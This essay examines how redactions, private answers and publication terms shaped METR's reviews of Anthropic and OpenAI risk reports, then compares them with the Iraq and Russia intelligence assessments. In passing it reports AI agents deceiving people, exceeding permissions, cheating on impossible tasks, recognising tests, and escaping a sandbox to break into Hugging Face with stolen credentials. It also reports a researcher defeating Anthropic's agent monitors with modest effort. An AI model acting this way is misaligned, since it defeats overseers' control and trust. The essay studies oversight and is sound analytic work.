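
The published review includes only the disagreements that remained at the end. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed some problems in the report and settled others in conversation. This process improved the report, but a short list of objections may mean either that the first draft was strong or that the two sides argued at length in private before publication.

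### Labels and private answers in March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counted five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons".

METR would have changed the fifth label to "public safety and operational security reasons". "Public safety" suggests that the text could help someone harm the public, and "operational security" that it would also reveal how Anthropic protects its own systems. This small change is useful because a reader might readily accept the first reason but want to ask more about the second.

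METR was more lenient about the other four. It called their labels appropriate, although it wrote that one of the passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. A stricter reviewer would have asked Anthropic to correct that label too. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little disadvantage to itself.

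The redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions, and private correspondence probably had more. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions and withdrew or softened criticisms in response to some of the answers. It marked the withdrawn criticisms "Issue resolved by private correspondence".

Readers learn more from some of these marks than from others. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this was little evidence of anything without an explanation for the change. Anthropic then told METR something about the cause, and METR dropped the objection without publishing the explanation. Readers can see that METR raised a reasonable question and was satisfied with the answer, but they can't judge whether the answer would have satisfied them.

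In another case, METR published Anthropic's answer. METR had suggested that Anthropic check whether the model reasoned openly about cheating when it cheated on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that the model generally did. The reply is still unverified, but readers at least know what METR relied on.

METR gave more detail about a third criticism. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. METR at first considered the information about this scan significantly inadequate, but reduced the issue to a minor one after Anthropic privately sent more results. Readers can judge how much doubt remains because METR disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people at Anthropic had done a basic check of those tasks, which did not seem more worrying than the rest.

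Private answers did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR that an experiment testing whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. Private details about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 also made METR doubt that the good behaviour of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was strong evidence of how Opus 4.6 would behave.

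METR reviewed what Anthropic had removed from the report, but it did not apply its four tests to any of this correspondence or review whether the private answers should have been in the report. This is a large gap in the procedure. A developer that redacts a fact from its report has to mark the redaction and give a reason, but it has to do neither if it leaves the fact out and mentions it only when the reviewer asks. The exchange can still lead to disclosure. When METR asked for the model's score on one test, Anthropic first answered privately, then added information to the revised report that fully resolved the issue.

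Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto it altogether. METR said it had accepted the veto because the process was still a pilot, and that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. During publication review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It disclosed the change and wrote that none of its major conclusions depended on the information.

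METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It suspected that the model could often recognise a test as artificial and behave differently. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not depend on METR's access, and it would not have been available for a review completed before release.

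### A conclusion that outran its evidence

Readers could assess more of METR's May 2026 review, because its main criticisms concerned evidence that Anthropic had published. The review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone.

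Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also wrongly counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR had raised a related problem in March. Anthropic had written that none of 16 staff members believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that, according to the system card, three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Both documents were public, so any careful reader could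 have found the discrepancy by comparing them.

In May, METR also criticised the structure of Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on whether its models could fully automate research. AI could contribute to the danger well before that point by speeding up research substantially. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

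The statement "METR agreed that the risk was very low" is accurate but misleading, because it suggests that METR endorsed Anthropic's case. METR rejected that case and reached the same conclusion for different reasons. This matters for later models because evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research will not apply to a more capable model, and a company that reused the same argument would have little evidence to support it.

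The February report also shows a limit of marking redactions where they occur. In the version Anthropic published, the table of contents has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. The entry shows that an appendix was removed, but without its title, readers cannot tell which of the report's claims it supported.

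### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, has a section on "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the company's scaling policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose redactions in its public risk reports. Such a rule works well when a paragraph is missing, but it is less clear how it applies when a company states its uncertainty in the private version and words the same point more firmly in public.

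The report's account of research speed raises this difficulty. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

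The public statement was not false, because Anthropic could believe that the speed-up factor was probably below 2 but could plausibly be higher. However, someone who reads "not yet" will assume that Anthropic had measured the speed-up and found it clearly below 2.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing sentence could matter. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration. The true factor then has a 46% chance of being above 2. If the estimate was a little high, as Anthropic suspected, and should have been 1.85, the chance is still 31%. Few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that the chance was near one in three.

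The difference between 1.97 and 2, trivial for most purposes, matters here because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the pace of progress. An early-warning threshold is meant to make a company and its overseers act before they are sure of the danger. If the company announces only whether its best estimate is above or below the threshold, that warning is lost when the estimate is close. As Cotra noted, the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen, and an estimate just under 2 while progress is accelerating is a good reason to expect 2 soon.

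In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report waited almost twelve weeks for that correction. If research had doubled in speed, those weeks would have brought as much progress as nearly six months at the old rate.

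The firmer wording does not seem to have protected anything sensitive. The sentence about exceeding 2 reveals no training method, and a competitor could do little with a central estimate it already knew was below 2. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's figure of 1.97 in November but did not. By then the company had also told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, so the figure may have seemed less sensitive than it had in August. Even so, the August report could have included the private version's sentence about its uncertainty without giving any figure.

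### When the withheld examples are worse

Anthropic's August report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report separately for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their work relatively lightweight because they based it only on the internal version of the report. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic gave METR staff broader access, so they did not use the interviews and company data behind the November review.

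METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic monitors how its models behave when its employees use them. The private version of the risk report included examples, left out of the public version, that made the reviewers think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There is a security reason to withhold such examples, since they could help someone avoid detection, but removing them also made the safeguards look better than they were.

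The opposite happened with the compute estimates in 2025, when the hidden evidence supported Anthropic's case and removing it made the public version less convincing. Readers cannot assume that a company's missing evidence would have reassured them. Most of all, they need a reviewer to say which way the withheld material moved the reviewer's opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues did this without describing the examples in a way that would help anyone exploit them.

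Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. During publication review, the reviewers made minor edits in response to the company's comments but changed none of their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to let an unflattering review appear. It is weaker evidence of how the company uses its veto in general, because the public sees only the reviews that Anthropic did not block.

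In the March review, Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to say publicly that a review was under way. If a company vetoes a review that people know about, they will notice that it never appeared. The redaction statement on METR's November review mentions only Anthropic's right to redact non-public information and METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. This is closer to the arrangement METR said in March that it wanted.

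### What such a review can certify

A reviewer who has both versions of a report can certify how they differ. METR can count the passages missing from the public version, confirm that Anthropic marked them, and say whether the labels fit. It can also report that the private version is more worrying than the public one. METR would be taking a serious risk if it got these claims wrong, because the private version might come out later and others could check them against it.

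METR is less able to certify that the private version is true or complete, because it relies on what Anthropic wrote down and how Anthropic answers its questions. The mistake about training pressure came to light because METR happened to ask for more detail on that answer. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many other answers would have changed under the same questioning.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough even for the first job. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. He argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies, some of whom work in the same research centre. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. He also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

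The reviews partly answer this objection. An organisation that was merely being friendly would be unlikely to write that a company's evidence failed to support its conclusion, or that its monitoring was worse than it looked. Social ties could still affect judgments that readers cannot check, such as whether a redaction strikes a fair balance, and a more distant reviewer might not have approved all five redactions, as METR did in March. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can publish a criticism, but it cannot require Anthropic to restore a passage, run another test or delay a model.

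In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly prove or disprove. Making reviewers more independent would not solve this problem. When METR agrees that a risk is low, it is giving an expert opinion in a field where experts are still working out what would count as good evidence.

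On this view, secrecy does damage even if every reviewer is honest and every redaction has a good reason, because researchers improve their methods by arguing over evidence that all of them can see. METR's objections to the staff surveys can help other companies design better surveys, since anyone can read the objections and decide whether they are fair. Other companies cannot learn as much from the objection about refusals, which METR withdrew after an explanation that only it and Anthropic know.

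## The four-company risk report of May 2026 and evaluations at OpenAI

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR published the report in May 2026, and none of the four companies had the right to approve it, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March 2026 review of its sabotage report. METR called the four-company exercise a pilot and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

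### How METR made the report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes out while it works. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.

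METR wrote the public report last. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. After reading their comments, it made minor edits to correct or add information.

This procedure lets a company withhold facts but not control METR's conclusions. Suppose a company refuses to release the share of its agents that run without monitoring. METR can't print the figure, but it can still give its opinion of the monitoring, and the company can't make it soften that opinion. Under the OpenAI contract terms that require written approval, a company can object to both the figure and the opinion. The drawback of METR's procedure is that METR may publish a conclusion without the fact that best supports it.

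METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. But it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

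According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR produced some of the evidence itself, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Some of the incidents behind this finding came from METR's own tests and from published system cards, so outsiders can examine at least part of the record.

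Other evidence depended on what the companies chose to tell METR. METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained models to make their reasoning look legible. It also wrote that it was not aware of any agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and it gave weight to this absence of evidence. The absence is reassuring only if the companies would have noticed and reported such an action.

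### How the terms could bias the findings

Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the release of some of its non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn.

This *silent exit* could leave a sample of companies with relatively little to hide. If, hypothetically, five companies had joined and the one with the weakest monitoring had left, the public report would still list four participants and give no sign of a fifth. METR's worrying findings would still hold despite this bias, because a danger found at the more careful companies probably exists at the careless one too. Its reassuring findings would be harder to extend to other companies, since they would be based only on those willing to stay.

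METR defends the silent exit on the grounds that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. This is a reasonable defence for a pilot, since some of the four companies might not have joined without a way out, but it does not reduce the bias. In March, METR had Anthropic's permission to announce that a review was under way, which would have made a withdrawal visible.

METR also let companies anonymise facts about themselves. A reader may then learn that a weakness exists among the four companies but not where, which makes its danger hard to judge. Suppose the report had said that one unnamed company left some of its agents unmonitored, and that one unnamed company gave its agents unusually broad access to its computers. A single company with both problems would be in much more danger than two companies with one each. If the problems occurred independently and were equally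 likely at each company, the chance that they coincided would be one in four. The chance would be higher if companies that are careless about one safeguard tend to be careless about others.

METR knew which company was which and could take such combinations into account. It wrote that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. That may have made companies more willing to release facts, but it also protects the worst performer from public pressure. The progress report, for example, describes the companies' monitoring systems as varying in quality but doesn't rank them.

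Anonymity protects a company less when it is the only one to have allowed a particular test. Before the report came out, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the role of an AI model and trying to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find the same attack very hard.

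This could easily make Anthropic's monitoring look like the weakest of the four, simply because the company had let someone test it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks and found vulnerabilities there too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI told METR that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its working systems, but METR had not checked this.

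The companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". This creates a bias because individually minor removals add up. If a company removed eight examples of agents evading its monitor, each might be too minor to note, but someone who read all eight would probably conclude that evasion was routine. METR disclosed that companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, but it did not think these important enough to mention individually. Without those details, the published report supports METR's claims less strongly than the unredacted evidence does.

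METR also set what it called a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, again because of its relationships with the companies. A company that expects little resistance has a reason to request more redactions, including some it doesn't need. A reader who commented on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of this pilot, since the companies could have left without public consequences, while METR would have lost its evidence.

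METR wrote that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment, so these claims never reached the companies' redaction process. That is a good reason to omit any one claim, since an assessor shouldn't publish minor accusations it can't support. But METR did not say that it held favourable claims to the same standard. If it cut weakly supported criticism but not weakly supported praise, the report would make the companies look better than the evidence justified. Weakly supported criticism can also be useful in a risk assessment, because a suspicion that a safeguard doesn't work may be a good reason to test it.

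### Why a clean redaction statement says less than it seems to

METR opens the report by stating that, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This would still be true if the companies had removed dozens of minor details, so a hurried reader may be wrong to infer that they removed little. It would also be true if METR had dropped several unflattering claims or if a fifth company had withdrawn. A participant could even have concealed a serious incident from METR without making the statement false, since nobody can redact information that the assessor never received.

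Readers also can't tell from the statement how much is missing. Anthropic marked every removal in its 2025 pilot report, but in the four-company report an unmarked page may be complete or may be missing details that METR considered minor. In the statement, METR mainly says that it has seen the removed material and doesn't think it would change readers' minds about the conclusions. Readers who trust METR's judgment can give that opinion some weight, but it doesn't describe the missing evidence.

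METR deserves credit for disclosing these limits, which readers could not have discovered from the redaction statement alone. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" but that it stood by its conclusions, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. METR was less careful in its progress report for supporters, where it wrote that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access had let it set bounds on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". METR may well have needed fewer caveats about access, but the progress report does not mention silent exit or the unmarked removals.

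### OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 evaluation

OpenAI had more control over METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 because it reviewed the text before release. METR found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automating AI research or through *rogue replication*, in which an AI system copies itself and keeps running outside human control.

In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says that greater access and better methods made this evaluation more meaningful than METR's evaluations of past models. METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude were much more restricted. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. By 2025 METR could see more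 and publish its findings, but OpenAI could review what it wrote.

Sato listed three removals: checklist details, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that they had not changed METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend "as a robust formal oversight artifact".

METR had already seen everything that OpenAI asked it to remove, so the removals gave it no reason to change its mind, but they could still weaken the case that readers saw. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's checklist answers had increased METR's confidence that its test results were not misleading. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had also helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on tests. Two of the three removals therefore came from kinds of evidence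 that had helped persuade METR. Longer extracts might have let outsiders look for signs of deliberate underperformance that METR's automated review had missed.

Readers lost very little if the removed extracts only repeated what the shorter published ones showed. Sato's list is too brief to show whether they did.

METR later built on the GPT-5 finding in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the newer model a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because it saw no changes to the model's architecture or training incentives that would be critical to the risk. Outsiders can test a released model's abilities, but they mostly have to rely on the company's account of how it trained the model. Anyone who doubts the private evidence about GPT-5 should therefore have some doubt about the later finding too. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the later report as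 well.

The freer terms of the four-company report did not carry over to METR's next evaluation of an OpenAI model. On 26 June 2026, five weeks after the four-company report appeared, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the post. METR attributed the requirement to the sensitive information it had received, which included updated answers to the questionnaire from the four-company pilot. OpenAI had therefore answered similar questions under two quite different sets of publication terms within months. Readers need to check the terms of each report, since METR may negotiate better terms for one project but not for the next.

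### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

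CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or how.

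Korbak gives a different account. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it once she no longer needed it, but they had not. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

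In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the news site *The Information* concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR, and wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

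According to EconoTimes, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 22 October that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI considered unapproved for this use. The company said that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

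The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak's account rests on a conversation, and even if he reports it accurately, "the way I communicated" could refer to using an unapproved channel or to telling METR something OpenAI wanted to withhold. Disappearing messages make it harder for both OpenAI and the researchers to prove whether anyone shared too much. OpenAI could support its case by describing the violations in general terms, though it may have legal or security reasons not to.

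There is also no public evidence that the dismissals removed anything from METR's work. METR had published its Hugging Face report about a month before the dismissals became public, and its findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring still came out in October. Any harm is more likely to affect later assessments. The letter describes current employees as "afraid to speak". This is the view of three people in dispute with the company, but colleagues who saw METR's main contact lose his job could plausibly become more cautious with outsiders.

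An assessor depends on such people because it often doesn't know what to ask for. Suppose METR asks whether a monitor is running. An engineer knows that it failed for a week in May but is unsure whether she is allowed to say so. She can truthfully answer that it is running and leave out the failure. OpenAI would then have nothing to redact, and METR could publish a clean redaction statement in good faith. Even a justified dismissal of colleagues could make her more cautious if she didn't know what they had done wrong.

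In 2025, Anthropic let METR contact its employees privately. That arrangement offers some protection, but only if employees believe they can answer safely. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. If those contracts specify what staff may tell an assessor and through which channels, and OpenAI shows its staff those terms, the engineer will not have to guess what is allowed.

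## Intelligence assessments released without their sources

Readers cannot yet compare the findings in METR's reports with the evidence that companies withheld, but they can now make much of that comparison for two American intelligence assessments. In October 2002 the US government published a paper on Iraq's weapons, drawn partly from a secret estimate. In January 2017 it published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election but left out the secret evidence. In both cases, officials later released some of the withheld material, and congressional committees reported on what they had seen.

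### From a secret assessment to a public one

The CIA and the other agencies of the US *intelligence community* sometimes write joint assessments for the president, Congress and officials with security clearances. The most authoritative kind is a *National Intelligence Estimate*. To produce a public version, staff take the main conclusions, remove anything that could expose *sources and methods* (the people who pass on secrets and the technical means of collecting them), and edit the rest to read smoothly.

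The intelligence agencies both hold the evidence and assess what it shows. Anthropic let METR comment on the proposed cuts to its 2025 risk report before publishing it, but in both intelligence cases, congressional committees examined the cuts only after publication.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for the agencies' analysis. The standards date to 2007 and were revised in 2015 and reapproved in 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate two kinds of uncertainty, *probability* and *confidence*. Probability, which the directive calls likelihood, is the chance that something is true or will happen. Analysts express it in seven bands, including "unlikely" (20 to 45%), "likely" (55 to 80%), and "almost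 certain" (95 to 99%). Confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject.

A pair of coins shows the difference. Suppose a woman has never seen the first coin tossed, but has seen the second land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. She gives each a 50% chance of landing heads next time. Then each coin lands heads in 8 of its next 10 tosses. If she began by treating every possible bias as equally plausible, her new estimate after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is

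$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

For the first coin this is 9/12, or 75%. For the second it is 509/1,012, or 50.3%. She started with the same probability for both, but a little new evidence changed the first estimate a lot and hardly moved the second. An official who hears only "50%" doesn't know which coin she is talking about.

The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For example, they may not write "we have high confidence that an attack is likely", because a hurried reader will take "high" to mean the chance of an attack.

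The directive also tells analysts to consider alternative explanations and acknowledge significant contrary information. It says significant differences between agencies "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers". These customers are mainly government officials, and the directive has no separate rule for versions written for the public. An agency can therefore record a disagreement in the secret version but leave it out of the public one.

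### Iraq in October 2002

The 2002 Iraq estimate already did much of what Directive 203 would later require. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) from the estimate marks inferences with "we judge" or "we assess", prints objections from dissenting agencies and lists confidence levels for selected judgments. The council, which coordinates joint estimates, issued the classified text on 1 October. The CIA's public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), followed three days later, about a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force.

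The white paper had started as a separate project. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that analysts had been drafting it on and off since May 2002, after a request from senior national security officials. The staff thought their draft was weak, so they used the key judgments of the new estimate instead and removed the classified parts. Some of the wording changed in the process.

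| Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" |
| "we have little specific information on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with nothing about the lack of information |

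Intelligence analysts write "we judge" to show that they inferred a statement from incomplete evidence. Without those words, the statement reads as something the government knew. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counted five key findings that had lost such a phrase. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" in August 2026 made a private judgment sound firmer in much the same way.

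The white paper's later pages were sometimes more careful than its summary, and included two passages missing from the key judgments. In one, the CIA wrote that Iraq's production capacity and gaps in its accounts "strongly suggest" a chemical stockpile. In the other, it admitted that specific information on many aspects of the weapons programmes had yet to be uncovered, which it blamed on Iraqi concealment.

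The CIA also obscured which agencies disagreed. Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the likeliest use was artillery rockets. The white paper attributed the centrifuge view to "most intelligence specialists" and the view that the tubes were for conventional weapons to "some".

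That wording suggests a clear majority with a few doubters, but the Senate committee pointed out that the four agencies that analysed intelligence of every kind were split two to two. The "most agencies" of the secret estimate included two others that mainly collected intelligence. Readers of the white paper could not know about the even split, or that the nuclear experts were among the doubters.

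The white paper disclosed less about two other dissents, mentioning only what "most analysts" believed. The State Department's bureau had written that Iraq's activities did not add up to a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort. Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, had objected that a small Iraqi drone was probably meant for reconnaissance, while other agencies thought it was probably for spreading biological agents.

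The CIA also added the phrase "potentially against the US Homeland" to the white paper's sentence on how Iraq could deliver biological weapons. In the estimate, the agencies had discussed such attacks separately, and expected them if Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, believed his regime was about to fall, or possibly out of revenge. The white paper omitted these conditions. It also omitted the estimate's list of confidence levels, in which the agencies reported low confidence about when Saddam would use these weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

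Some cuts made Iraq look less dangerous. Carnegie lists several, including a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and the upper estimate of 500 tons for its chemical stockpile. The editors removed doubt more consistently than they kept alarming claims, even though a statement of doubt rarely reveals a source.

The intelligence officer in charge told the Senate committee that "we" was missing because he had not known whether the paper would name any agency as its author, so in May he told the drafters to avoid the first person. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything beneath it was an assessment. This is plausible, so the most damaging edits could have happened without anyone intending to mislead. But it does not explain why nobody expressed the same uncertainty in other words. In a 1998 white paper on the same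 subject, the agencies used "we" only once but still conveyed doubt with phrases such as "Iraq has apparently".

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public", which could not read the more careful classified text. It found that omitting the names of dissenting agencies gave readers an incomplete picture of the debate, particularly since those agencies were widely regarded as the leading experts on the disputed points. It also found that the phrase about the US homeland conveyed a level of threat inconsistent with the estimate.

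A public version that kept the caveats would have given readers better reasons to ask questions, especially about the nuclear programme, but it would still have repeated the agencies' mistakes. Inspectors never found the weapons. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported that the committee concluded the estimate's findings were often overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Most of the low-confidence judgments concerned what Saddam might do with his weapons, and they did not include the judgment that he had them.

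The public could not compare the two texts until July 2003, four months after the war began, when the government released the key judgments and some other extracts. Most of the estimate stayed secret. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that seeks the release of government records, requested a copy and received one from the CIA in June 2004. Only 14 of its 93 pages had any text, and nearly all of that text was already public.

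### Russian interference in the 2016 election

In December 2016 President Barack Obama told the intelligence agencies to report on Russian interference in that year's election and asked for a public version. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wrote the assessment. The most secret version is dated 30 December. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published a declassified version on 6 January 2017, together with its *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017).

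In 2017 the agencies preserved the expressions of uncertainty, whose removal had changed the finding in 2002. They kept "we assess", gave confidence levels and explained how these differ from likelihood. According to a notice repeated throughout, the document's conclusions were "identical to those in the highly classified assessment", but it did not include the full supporting information. The agencies had published the finding intact, but readers could not test the secret part of the case and would not get much help with it until 2025.

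All three agencies had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and harm the Democratic candidate, Hillary Clinton. They also had high confidence that he had developed a clear preference for Donald Trump. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Putin "aspired" to help Trump's chances of winning, while NSA had moderate confidence.

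All three agencies agreed with the judgment but differed over the evidence. The public version gave no probability for the judgment and did not explain NSA's lower confidence. Readers could not tell whether NSA doubted a source, wanted a second one or had seen contrary evidence. The public evidence for Putin's motives consisted largely of his own remarks, Russian state media output and the grudge he was thought to hold against Clinton.

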